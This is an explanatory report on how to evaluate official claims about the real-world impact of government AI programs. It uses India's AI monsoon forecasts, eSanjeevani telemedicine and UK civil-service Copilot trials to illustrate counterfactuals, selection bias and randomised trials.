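# Judging government claims about the real-world impact of deployed AI programs

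## What an official AI impact figure claims, and what would support it

Governments now use artificial intelligence in services as different as farm advice, tuberculosis care and office administration, and many publish figures for what these programs achieve. Economists who test social programs have spent decades working out how to tell whether a program changed anything. They define a program's impact as the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened to the same people, over the same period, without it. The second outcome, called the counterfactual, has to be estimated because no register or survey records it.

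Official figures make very different claims. Some 38 million farmers received AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival through an initiative of India's agriculture ministry, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. British government staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). AI tools in India's tuberculosis program "have resulted in" a 27% decline in adverse outcomes such as failed treatment, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

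The monsoon figure is a claim about delivery, and it would still be true if every farmer had deleted the message unread. The Copilot figure for time "saved" is a claim about the difference between how long a task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot, which staff estimated in a survey. The tuberculosis figure is a claim about cause, at least in its 2026 wording. Eleven months earlier, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Measures taken by the government to use AI in the public health* made the weaker claim that a 27% decline "is reported after deployment", which is only about timing.

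### From input to outcome

A program works through a chain of steps. It turns inputs, such as money, staff and software, into outputs, which are the things it delivers. People may use or ignore the outputs. Some users then change what they do, which may lead to better outcomes, meaning changes in people's lives or in a service. The table sets out this chain for the three programs and places the official figures at the steps they measure.

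| Link | Monsoon forecasts | Copilot | Tuberculosis prediction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Forecasting model, messaging system | 20,000 licences | Model, patient records |
| Output | Messages to farmers (38 million recipients) | Drafts, summaries, meeting notes | Warnings about high-risk patients |
| Use | Farmers read and believe the forecast | Staff open the tool (about 80% in a given month) | Health workers read the warnings |
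| Changed behaviour | Farmers change what or when they plant | Staff spend less time on a task (26 minutes a day, by their own estimate) | Health workers give flagged patients more attention |
| Outcome | Harvests and incomes | Quicker or better public services | Fewer failed treatments and deaths (27% decline) |

People drop out at every step between receiving a message and benefiting from it, and the losses multiply. Suppose half the recipients of a message read it, a third of the readers act on it, and a fifth of those who act harvest more as a result. The program has then helped one recipient in thirty. These shares are invented, and the real ones could be far higher or lower, but they can't be worked out from a count of recipients.

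Impact is a comparison with what would have happened without the program. An evaluator can make that comparison at any link, for instance by estimating how many more farmers changed their planting date than would have done so anyway. A figure from the bottom row is therefore not necessarily an impact figure. The tuberculosis figure concerns an outcome that matters a great deal to patients, but to show impact it must be compared with the number of failed treatments there would have been without the tool.

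### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Statisticians define a program's effect on a person as the difference between two possible outcomes. For one farmer, Y(1) is her income this season if she gets the forecast, and Y(0) is her income this season if she does not. The effect of the forecast on her income is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these incomes ever occurs, because she either gets the forecast or doesn't, and collecting more data later cannot recover the other.

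Evaluators therefore estimate the average effect over a group, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average, instead of the effect on each individual. This equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), so they can estimate the first average from one set of people and the second from another, as long as the two sets are alike.

Users and non-users of a service are seldom alike. Take the raw difference between their average outcomes, then subtract and add back the users' average Y(0):

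users' Y(1) − non-users' Y(0) = (users' Y(1) − users' Y(0)) + (users' Y(0) − non-users' Y(0))

The first bracket after the equals sign is the program's effect on its users. The second is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the two groups without the program.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers who use an advice app earn 63,000 rupees a season and farmers who don't earn 48,000. The raw difference is 15,000, but the users own more irrigated land and would have earned 60,000 without the app. The app's effect on them is 3,000 rupees, and the other 12,000 is selection bias. An official with complete and accurate income records would still see only the 63,000 and the 48,000, and would report a gain five times the true effect.

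The bias can also make a program look worse than it is. India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare says the country's tuberculosis tool identifies, at the start of treatment, patients with a high risk of an adverse outcome. Those patients would do worse than the others even without the tool, so comparing flagged with unflagged patients could make a helpful tool look harmful.

Selection bias can reverse a finding. *Evaluating Policy Impact* (Leigh, 2023), a speech by an Australian assistant minister, describes Scared Straight, an American policy that took juvenile offenders into jails for a day to meet hardened adult criminals. Studies that compared participants with youths who had chosen not to take part suggested that it cut crime by up to half, but randomised trials suggested it made participants substantially more likely to offend.

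### The Comprehensive Child Development Program

Another shortcut is to use people's own past outcomes as an estimate of Y(0). This avoids comparing different kinds of people, but it assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same without the program.

Starting in 1990, the US Department of Health and Human Services tested the Comprehensive Child Development Program for low-income families with young children. Each family got a case manager, who arranged services such as child care, parenting education and job training for up to five years. The employment rate among mothers in the program doubled over those years, but Leigh notes that it also doubled in a control group of mothers whom the program did not serve. Leigh takes the example from Jon Baron of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy.

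The control group existed because the department had commissioned an independent evaluation alongside the program. *National Impact Evaluation of the Comprehensive Child Development Program* (St.Pierre, Layzer and colleagues, 1997) followed 4,410 families at 21 sites, with 2,213 randomly assigned to the program and 2,197 to the control group. In both groups, children's vocabulary scores rose, mothers earned more, fewer families relied on food stamps and fewer mothers were depressed. After five years, the evaluators found no statistically significant effect on mothers' economic self-sufficiency or parenting skills, and no meaningful effect on children's development. They wrote that with data on participants alone, they "might have concluded that the program had worked quite well". Many local projects had run their own evaluations and reported the same encouraging trends.

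The control families did better over time because children grow up and their mothers go back to education and find jobs. The projects had also recruited families at a hard time, when they were expecting a baby or had just had one, and 44% of them had a household income under $5,000 a year. Many families in that position will be better off five years later whatever a government does.

The program did deliver its services. Families stayed for more than three years on average, at a total cost of about $47,000 each, and used a wide range of services. The outcomes did not change, however, so a report on services delivered would have been accurate but misleading.

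Many control families found services for themselves. Children in the control group spent 25.3 hours a month in centre-based care, compared with 42.8 hours for children in the program. The trial therefore measured what the program added to the other services available to families, which is what a government needs to know. Similarly, an AI forecast should be compared with what a farmer can already learn from the radio, her neighbours and her own sense of the season. The program might also have improved local services for everybody, including control families, which would have hidden part of its effect. St.Pierre and colleagues judged that such changes would have come too slowly to matter within five years.

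Disappointments like this one are common. Leigh notes that of ten American job-training programs tested in sizeable randomised trials, one had raised earnings after six years. Even when a program is well designed and well run, an encouraging trend among participants is therefore weak evidence that it works.

### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) chooses at random who gets a program, which Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about program evaluation, likens to a coin toss. Owning irrigated land or being keen to find work doesn't affect who is chosen, so the average Y(0) is the same in both groups except for chance. The selection-bias bracket in the formula above therefore averages out to zero, and the raw difference, which was misleading for the advice app, becomes a fair estimate of the effect.

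People randomly assigned to a program do not always use it. Nobody could force families to use the child development program, and some left within six months. St. Pierre and colleagues still based their main comparison on every family assigned to the program, including those who left early. This comparison estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered a program, counting people who never used it. Dropping the families who left would have reintroduced selection bias, because families who leave differ from those who stay.

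The intention-to-treat effect, or the average effect of the offer, is usually smaller than the effect on users. If 40 of every 100 farmers sent a message open it and gain 3,000 rupees each, the intention-to-treat effect is 1,200 rupees per farmer. A ministry deciding whether to send messages to a whole state should use the 1,200 figure, because some people there won't open them either. Dividing 1,200 by 0.4 gives the 3,000 rupee effect on farmers who open the message, assuming an unopened message has no effect.

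Researchers often convert effects on test scores and symptom scales into standard deviations (SD), because the original units mean little to outsiders. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. One of the 21 child development sites did raise children's scores on a vocabulary test, by 9.4 points or 0.63 SD. That would move a child from the middle of the control group to about its 74th percentile, and St.Pierre and colleagues call it a moderately large effect.

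Even when a perfect lottery decides who gets a program, the two groups' results can differ by chance, and a confidence interval shows how large that uncertainty is. Suppose that 50% of jobseekers with an AI careers adviser find work, against 47% of those without. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −3 to 9 points, which is compatible with a harmful program and with a very good one. With 5,000 in each group, it runs from about 1 to 5 points. The 95% means that if the trial were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

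This means that when a program has no effect, about one comparison in twenty will still appear to show one. The successful child development site was one of 21, and the evaluators checked more than 30 outcomes at each. Its gains covered children's scores, family income and parenting attitudes, which makes pure luck less likely, but the evaluators could not say which of the site's features was responsible. A government that publishes results from its best district raises the same doubt about luck, especially if it doesn't publish results from the other districts.

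A confidence interval accounts only for chance. A survey of ten million app users would give a very narrow interval around the 15,000-rupee difference, but that difference would still be five times too large.

Trials need outcome data, and much of it already exists as administrative data, the records an agency keeps to run a service, such as case registers and payment files. Using these records can make a trial cheap. Leigh cites an American trial on helping low-income students enrol in college, which cost $159,000 because the researchers could rely on such records. They still needed a control group to estimate what would have happened without the help, because records of people in a program, however complete, don't contain Y(0), the outcomes those people would have had without it.

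### Why an accuracy score does not settle the matter

Unlike the designers of the child development program, AI developers can draw on model evaluations, which they run before release to test what a model can do outside the service that will use it. These often produce impressive scores, but accuracy is measured by comparing a model's output with the truth, while measuring impact requires comparing people's outcomes with and without the model. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), a guide from a research network specialising in randomised evaluations, warns that technical performance and engagement data cannot by themselves show whether learning, health or income improves.

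A hypothetical example shows how much a model's accuracy can differ from its effect on patients. A clinic has 100 tuberculosis patients whose treatment would fail without a nurse's visit, and a model correctly flags 90 of them. Nurses have time to visit half of those, and one visit in five prevents a failure, so the 45 visits prevent 9 failures. But experienced nurses would have picked out and visited 30 of the 100 without the model, so the model adds 15 visits and prevents 3 failures. A perfect model would flag all 100, add 20 visits and prevent 4 failures. In this clinic, the number of nurses matters far more than the last ten points of accuracy. Finding that out requires more than a test of the model alone. It requires a deployment-level evaluation, which tests what changes when real staff and users work with the system in a real service.

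Accuracy still matters, since a model that flags patients at random is unlikely to help anyone. But how much a given level of accuracy helps depends on what the model replaces. The Press Information Bureau lists an AI reader of chest X-rays, used in eight Indian states and territories, as a way around the shortage of specialists. With the same accuracy, such a reader could have a large impact in a district with no radiologist and almost none in a city hospital with several.

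## Counting people reached

The number of people reached is the easiest figure for a government to produce, because the software that delivers a service logs every message, call or consultation. Officials add up the log entries and publish the total. Even if the total is accurate, it counts events rather than people.

One person can appear in a log many times. If the average patient used a telemedicine service three times, 300 million consultations would mean 100 million patients. Matching entries by phone number removes most of the repeats, although families share phones and some people have two. Adding up totals from different years brings repeats back. *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, by PxD, a nonprofit that designs phone services for farmers, describes a 2024 pilot that sent rainfall forecasts to 8.6 million farmers in five Indian states.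 The much larger 2025 program included four of those states, so a two-year total would count many farmers twice.

Logs also can't show whether anyone read a text message, only that it arrived. Voice call logs give more evidence of attention. In Odisha, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India–Kharif 2025*, researchers could sort farmers by how often they answered forecast calls and how much they listened to.

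### eSanjeevani's 282 million consultations

Some people use a service without using its AI features. India's telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, includes software that organises a patient's complaints and suggests conditions that could explain them. The Press Information Bureau reports that 282 million consultations "benefited" between April 2023 and November 2025, and that AI-recommended diagnoses aided 12 million.

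Twelve million of the 282 million consultations, about 4%, included an AI-recommended diagnosis. Yet the same document describes all 282 million as supported "with AI-assisted differential diagnosis", more than 23 times the number in its table. The software may have helped to organise complaints in many of the other consultations, but that is a different and smaller kind of help. The document also changes the unit, calling the 12 million "patients" in its summary but listing them as consultations in its table.

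The 12 million figure counts uses of the software. It does not show whether the doctor looked at the suggestion, would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, or was right to follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software changed the doctor's mind in 5% of the 12 million consultations, two-thirds of the time for the better and otherwise for the worse. It would then have improved 400,000 diagnoses and worsened 200,000, a net gain of 200,000, or less than 0.1% of the 282 million. The real figure could be much higher, particularly if the doctors are inexperienced.

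### India's 2025 monsoon forecasts

If a farmer who relies on rain sows at the first showers, a dry spell may kill the seedlings, and if she waits too long, she loses part of the growing season. India's weather department forecasts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date has little correlation with when steady rains begin elsewhere.

In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent farmers a local forecast by text message. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* puts the number of recipients at 38.8 million in 13 states, which other accounts round down to 38 million. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team divided the area into cells roughly 200 km across. Each week they estimated the probability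 that lasting rains would begin in each cell in the first, second, third or fourth week ahead, or later. Rains counted as lasting if a five-day wet spell had no ten-day dry spell in the 30 days after it. The estimates combined historical rain-gauge records with two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS. The team chose these two after a comparison of six models, described in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026).

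Aitken and colleagues tested their forecast against a baseline that accounts for what farmers already know. Forecasters often use only the historical pattern of when the rains start. But by late June, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the rains are late and probably close. In one region, the historical pattern gave a 9% chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June. Given that the rains had not yet come, the chance was 42%. A model that beats only the historical pattern might give farmers no new information. Against the tougher baseline, the blended forecast was about 15% more accurate one week ahead in tests on the years 2000 to 2024, and its advantage shrank but lasted out to four weeks.

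The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for the forecast because it reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that the forecast predicted the pause three weeks ahead and that farmers had no other guidance about it.

This is good evidence that the forecast was accurate, but it came too late for some farmers. Messages went to 28 cells, and in seven of them the rains had already begun, by the researchers' own definition, before the first forecast went out. Farmers in those seven cells still count as reached. Some specialists also doubt that a start date is enough to plant by. Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at a dryland farming institute in Hyderabad, argues in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that the messages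 should also cover soil moisture, heat stress and the stage a crop has reached.

### What the phone surveys can show

The evidence that farmers used the forecasts comes from phone surveys in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh, in which 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted planting decisions such as when to sow or how to prepare the land. PxD reports that the surveyors drew 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh at random from the rolls of a financial support scheme for landholding farmers. Government call centres then phoned them. Random selection is a strength because a survey of volunteers would have attracted the keenest users.

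Asking about decisions instead of harvests was also sensible. Aitken and colleagues point out that a cautious farmer may respond to a forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the drought doesn't come, her harvest is smaller, but she was still right to protect herself, and one season's profits can't show the value of that protection. They conclude that if farmers understand a forecast correctly, a change in their decisions is the better sign that it is useful to them.

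That test requires a change caused by the forecast, and the surveys had no comparison group. Farmers revise their plans every year as the weather unfolds, and in 2025 they had good reason to, because the monsoon came early and then suddenly stopped. If 25% of farmers would have reported a change without any message, the forecasts changed the plans of 6% to 27%. Across 38.8 million recipients, that is 2.3 million to 10.5 million farmers, compared with 12 million to 20 million if every reported change is credited to the forecasts. The 25% is a guess, but a survey of similar farmers who got no message could have measured the actual figure.

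People who ignore calls from unknown numbers probably ignore texts from them too. PxD gives the number of farmers selected but not the number who answered. Suppose 40% answered and 40% of those had changed their plans. The share of all selected farmers who changed their plans could then be anywhere from 16%, if none of those who didn't answer had, to 76%, if all of them had.

The answers are also uncertain. To report a change, a farmer has to remember both what she did and what she had planned before the message came. She may also want to please the caller, because a government call centre is asking her about a government message and got her name from a list of people who receive government money. Memory errors could bias the answers in either direction, but politeness would tend to increase the number of farmers who report a change.

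One part of the 2025 program did have a randomised comparison. In Odisha, farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of a district) got the forecast by voice call and text, while farmers in 61 other blocks got only the text. Surveyors interviewed about 1,000 farmers in each group. The experiment can measure the effect of adding voice calls to texts, but not the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups received it. PxD's registry lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

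No survey or outcome results from the 2026 season appear to be public as of early December 2026. Meanwhile, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reported in May that the weather department had launched its own AI model, and Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes AI forecasts that farmers in Telangana can get on WhatsApp. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes a delayed monsoon after an official forecast of an early arrival in Kerala. By 8 July farmers had sown about 9.2 million hectares less than a year earlier, according to IANS's *El Nino* (2026). Any evaluation of the 2026 forecasts will have to separate their effect from that of the late rain.

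### The village trial in Telangana

The strongest evidence that monsoon forecasts help Indian farmers comes from an earlier randomised trial, run in 250 villages in Telangana in 2022 and described in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 100 villages a forecast, offered 50 insurance against a late monsoon, and used 100 as a control group. The forecast and control groups each had about 500 households, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

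The forecast came from a statistical model built at a climate institute in Potsdam, Germany, and gave farmers about 40 days' notice. Field staff delivered it in person, along with its record of being right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years. They worked with a crop research institute that local farmers know and trust. Over 85% of the farmers took up the offer.

Before hearing the forecast, each farmer spread ten beans across a calendar to show when she expected the rains. Early rains make for a longer, better season, so the forecast of an average monsoon was bad news for farmers who expected early rains and good news for those who expected late ones. The two groups' responses would cancel out in an overall average, so the table splits farmers into thirds by what they had expected and compares each third with control farmers who had similar expectations. A p-value is the probability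 of a difference at least this large if the forecast had no effect.

| Rains the farmer had expected | Land cultivated | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −22% (p = 0.003) | −9% (p = 0.417) | −$401 (p = 0.089) |
| Average | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late | +21% (p = 0.061) | +31% (p = 0.017) | No clear change |

Farmers therefore believed the forecast and acted on it in the expected direction. Their beliefs about the start of the rains were also 26% closer to the true date than those of the control group. Profits did not clearly rise in any third of the farmers. Floods in July destroyed crops in many villages, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected late rains earned about $498 more than similar control farmers, but the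 group was so small that the estimate is compatible with no gain. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Household welfare improved slightly. Food consumption rose by 7%, or $0.87 per person over 30 days (p = 0.040), and an index of economic well-being rose by 0.06 SD (p = 0.048). The evidence for the food increase was weaker after the researchers corrected for testing several welfare outcomes. The corrected figure was 0.249, meaning that about a quarter of findings accepted at that level would be false.

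Graham and Hoyer (2025), in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, a Google blog post, write that the trial found "an almost doubling" of farmers' annual income. The website of the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the University of Chicago group that led the forecasting work, carries a similar statement. The main results in the October 2025 version of the paper show no such increase. Even the $498 gain is less than half of average farm profit in the comparable control group, and it applies to one third of the farmers who escaped the floods.

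The trial supports the 2025 program's premise that farmers will change what they plant if they get an accurate local forecast early enough. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the 2025 forecast gave at most four weeks' notice, came from a different model and arrived as a text message, without a visitor to explain it. The Innovation Commission cites a trial in Maharashtra in which weather and market texts changed nothing, possibly because farmers were getting up to a hundred messages a month. The first trial also left out heavily irrigated villages, where the start of the rains matters less, but the national program covered Punjab and Haryana, where most farmland is irrigated.

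One difference favours the 2025 program. In Telangana, the forecast mattered most to farmers it surprised, and the clearest welfare gain (0.14 SD) was among those who had expected the rains too early. There may have been many more such farmers in 2025, because news reports had led people to expect an early monsoon.

### From messages sent to farmers better off

The table uses a rough multiplication to show how much the result depends on steps nobody has measured. Each percentage is an assumption and applies to the farmers left after the step above. The 75% for timing is based on the share of cells where the first message came before the rains, although cells differ in population. The 40% for changed decisions is based on the phone surveys, assuming that they are accurate and apply to farmers who read the message.

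| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message arrives before the rains | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Farmer reads and understands it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Farmer changes a decision because of it | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| The change leaves the farmer better off | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Farmers better off, out of 38.8 million | 175,000 | 1.3 million | 7.8 million |

The generous total is 45 times the cautious one, though none of the assumptions is outlandish. The third step, the share of farmers who change a decision because of the forecast, matters most. Moving it from 5% to 40% while keeping the other steps at their middle values raises the total from about 440,000 to 3.5 million. Moving any other step from its low value to its high value multiplies the total by less than two and a half. If the ministry could pay to measure only one of these rates, it should measure the third, which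 requires a comparison group.

The table leaves out farmers who hear the forecast from a neighbour. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth quotes one recipient in Madhya Pradesh who passed the forecast on, and in a trial in Pakistan, farmers without forecasts adjusted their behaviour when more of their peers had them. Burlig and colleagues looked for such sharing in Telangana and found no sign that it had changed neighbours' beliefs. A count of recipients could therefore understate reach, though probably not by enough to offset the losses in the table.

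### The claim of $100 per dollar

Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, says the forecasts are likely generating "more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested by the government". He knows the evidence as well as anyone, but he is not an outside judge of the program. He co-directs the Chicago initiative and co-founded PxD, which repeats the claim (PxD, 2025).

The Innovation Commission puts the total cost at about $0.027 per farmer, including forecasting, message testing and delivery. A return of 100 to one requires an average gain of $2.70 per farmer messaged. If "invested by the government" covers only the cost of sending messages, under half a cent each, an average gain of 50 cents would be enough. Donors paid part of the other costs.

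Nobody has measured the gain from the 2025 program. The case for the claim rests on four trials of other services, which found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. Even a $5 gain would be a return of 185 to one. But the Odisha trial tested farming advice as well as weather information, and the Colombian trial included market prices and produced an imprecise estimate.

The Telangana trial provides another check. Its extra $0.87 of food per person comes to about $4.35 a month for a household of five. Farmers who got texts would need only 62% of that gain, for a single month, to reach $2.70. This is encouraging, but the food result is uncertain, and the trial's forecast was delivered by hand rather than by text.

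The 2025 program cost about $1.05 million, so a 100-to-1 return would require about $105 million in gains. Divided among the farmers left better off, that is $13 each in the generous column of the multiplication table, $80 in the middle column and $600 in the cautious one. These figures don't account for the losses of farmers who changed their plans and did worse. Gains of $13 or $80 are believable for a farmer who switches crops or avoids losing her seed. A gain of $600 is harder to believe, because it is more than half of the $971 that the average control farmer in Telangana earned from farming in the season.

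The claim is plausible mainly because text messages are so cheap, so the ministry was right to send them. But it is still a projection, and a benefit can be many times its cost and still be very small. A gain of $2.70 is less than 0.3% of that $971 profit. The profit estimates in Telangana were uncertain by hundreds of dollars, so detecting a gain that small would take a trial with millions of farmers. Comparing the planting decisions of farmers who did and did not get the message would take far fewer farmers.

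## Time saved, as reported by staff

In the Indian phone surveys, farmers reported what they had done after a forecast. Office staff who are asked how much time an AI tool saved them have a harder question to answer, because they must estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot in the British civil service measured time saved in different ways. The Government Digital Service collected estimates from users across government and arrived at 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares users with non-users. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relies mainly on diaries and checks them by timing a few people at work. Both departments also took part in the cross-government trial, so the three sets of results are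 not fully independent.

| | Cross-government | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who got them | Staff of 12 organisations | Volunteers and nominees, first come, first served | About 70% volunteers, 30% drawn at random |
| Who answered | 7,115 users (36%) | 1,716 users (48%) and 2,535 non-users (27%) | 300 users (32%) |
| What they reported | Minutes saved on an average day | Minutes spent a day on each of eight tasks | Length of each Copilot task in one week, and its likely length without Copilot |
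| Comparison | None beyond the users' own estimates | Users with non-users, adjusted for measured differences | Each user's two figures for the same task |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | 19 minutes saved a day | 1.3 hours saved per document drafted, 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |

### The 26-minute estimate

Near the end of a three-month trial in late 2024, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They picked a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to more than an hour. Analysts replaced each band with its midpoint, counted the top band as 60 minutes and took the average. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour. The cap lowers the average a little, because a person who saved two hours counts as having saved one.

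The mix of people who answered probably inflates the reported time savings. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the past 30 days. The two measures differ, but the gap suggests that many people who didn't use the tool also didn't answer the survey. Respondents also knew that they would lose Copilot after the trial, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. The Department for Work and Pensions warns that a wish to keep the tool may have influenced people's answers in its own trial.

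The Government Digital Service advised readers to consider the figure alongside other research on the value of such savings. The ministerial statement on the trial, the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), was less careful. It called the methodology "robust" and said people saved 26 minutes, without mentioning that they had estimated this themselves.

### From 26 minutes a day to two weeks a year

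The Government Digital Service estimated that users could save 13 days over a full working year. Saving 26 minutes a day over 230 working days comes to 5,980 minutes, or just under 100 hours, which is about 13 days of seven and a half hours. The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, reported this as "nearly 2 working weeks". Thirteen days is nearly two calendar weeks but 2.6 five-day working weeks, so the press release understated the estimated saving.

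The assumptions behind the calculation matter more than that slip. It applies the saving reported in one autumn to the whole year, although users might get better at using Copilot or lose interest in it. Use in Outlook had already fallen by 10% from its peak when the trial ended. The calculation also assumes that everyone works full time, and that 26 minutes scattered across each day are worth as much as a free day at the end of the month.

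Government Technology's *AI could save civil servants two weeks each year* also converts the saving into 1,130 people getting a full year back. That number matches 20,000 people times 13 days, divided by a 230-day year, so it applies the respondents' average to every licence holder. The total falls to about 900 people if the inactive fifth saved nothing, and to about 400 if only the 7,115 respondents saved any time.

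### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions gave its licences to head-office staff, often because a manager or colleague had nominated them. In February 2025 it surveyed every licence holder, and in March it surveyed a sample of staff without licences, chosen to match the licence holders on grade and business area. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The evaluators could then compare the times reported by the two groups, so nobody had to estimate a saving for this comparison.

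That improves on asking users alone, but the groups were different to begin with. Licence holders had much more experience of AI and had been much keener to get Copilot. The department therefore used regression adjustment, which estimates the gap between users and non-users who are alike on the characteristics in the survey. In simple form:

minutes on a task = a + b × (has a licence) + c × (measured characteristics) + error

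The estimated effect of Copilot is b, the difference that remains after allowing for the measured characteristics.

In a hypothetical office, staff who are keen on AI would spend 60 minutes a day on email without Copilot, and everyone else would spend 40. Copilot saves each user 10 minutes a day. Four in five licence holders are keen on AI, compared with one in five non-holders. Licence holders therefore average 46 minutes and non-holders 44, which makes Copilot seem to add 2 minutes. Comparing licence holders with non-holders separately among keen staff (50 minutes against 60) and among other staff (30 against 40) gives the true saving of 10 minutes.

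Now suppose managers nominate the quickest of the keen staff for licences, and these people would have spent only 55 minutes on email without one. Keen staff with licences now spend 45 minutes on email and keen staff without them spend 60, but a third of that apparent 15-minute saving is false. Adjusting for grade, age or interest in AI cannot remove the error if the survey has no data on how quickly people worked before. Assigning licences at random would have avoided it.

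Before any adjustment, the department estimated a saving of 10 minutes. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health raised the estimate only to 11 or 12. Adding interest in AI raised it to 19, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22. The department suggests that staff interested in AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway. It had committed to the full set of adjustments before collecting data, so it did not choose them to get the largest estimate. All nine versions of the model showed a saving.

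Even so, the jump from 11 to 19 minutes is a reason for caution. The intervals before and after it do not overlap, so the choice of which characteristics to adjust for affects the estimate more than chance does. If one measured trait can move the estimate by eight minutes, an unmeasured one might do the same in either direction. Interest in AI is also hard to adjust for here, because the department asked about it after people had used Copilot for months. Users who had come to like the tool may have remembered wanting it more than they did.

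The 19 minutes also seems to be an average per task rather than a day's total saving. The department published an estimate for each of the eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and these average 19 minutes and add up to 155. But a total saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to believe, since only 30% of the same users said that Copilot saved them over an hour. Overlap between tasks may explain part of the discrepancy, because somebody who looks up a rule, summarises it and emails the summary to a colleague could count the same half-hour three times.

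Users in this trial also answered a direct question about time saved. Besides the 30% who chose more than an hour, 33% chose 30 to 60 minutes and 27% chose less than 30. Those answers average about 37 minutes a day under the Government Digital Service's scoring method. The estimate for the same people using the same tool is therefore 19, 37 or 155 minutes, depending on the question and the calculation.

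### A diary with deductions

The Department for Business and Trade chose about 30% of its Copilot licence holders at random, which should have shown how the tool works for people who had not asked for it. But only about 18% of them returned a usable diary, compared with 35% of volunteers, so they supplied about 54 of the 300 usable diaries.

Diarists listed each task they had used Copilot for in one week, how long it took, and how long they would have expected it to take without Copilot. The expected time is still a guess, but it is easier to guess for one memo written that week than for an average day. The department also asked whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If they hadn't used the output, or wouldn't otherwise have done the task, analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

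| Task | Hours saved, before deductions | Hours saved, after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The table shows eight of the 15 kinds of task for which the department published both figures. Weighting all 15 by how often they appeared in the diaries gives a saving of roughly 56 minutes per diarist per working day before the deductions and 24 minutes after them. The deductions, which are based on two questions, remove more than half of the reported saving. That may be too much, because a summary that nobody would otherwise have had time to write can still be worth having.

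As a check on the diaries, the department watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without, and a second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, against more than 41 for non-users, and did so more accurately. They made a PowerPoint slide nearly eight minutes faster, but it scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for non-users. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved time on data analysis. With two or three people on each side in each comparison, one unusually skilled person could reverse any of these results. But timed tests also need a quality score, because the slide task would have looked like a success if only speed had been measured.

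As another check, Microsoft's usage data show that the department's licence holders took an average of 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save 23 minutes. That is possible for a meeting summary, but the diaries recorded a saving of 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, for an email.

### Turning a saved minute into output

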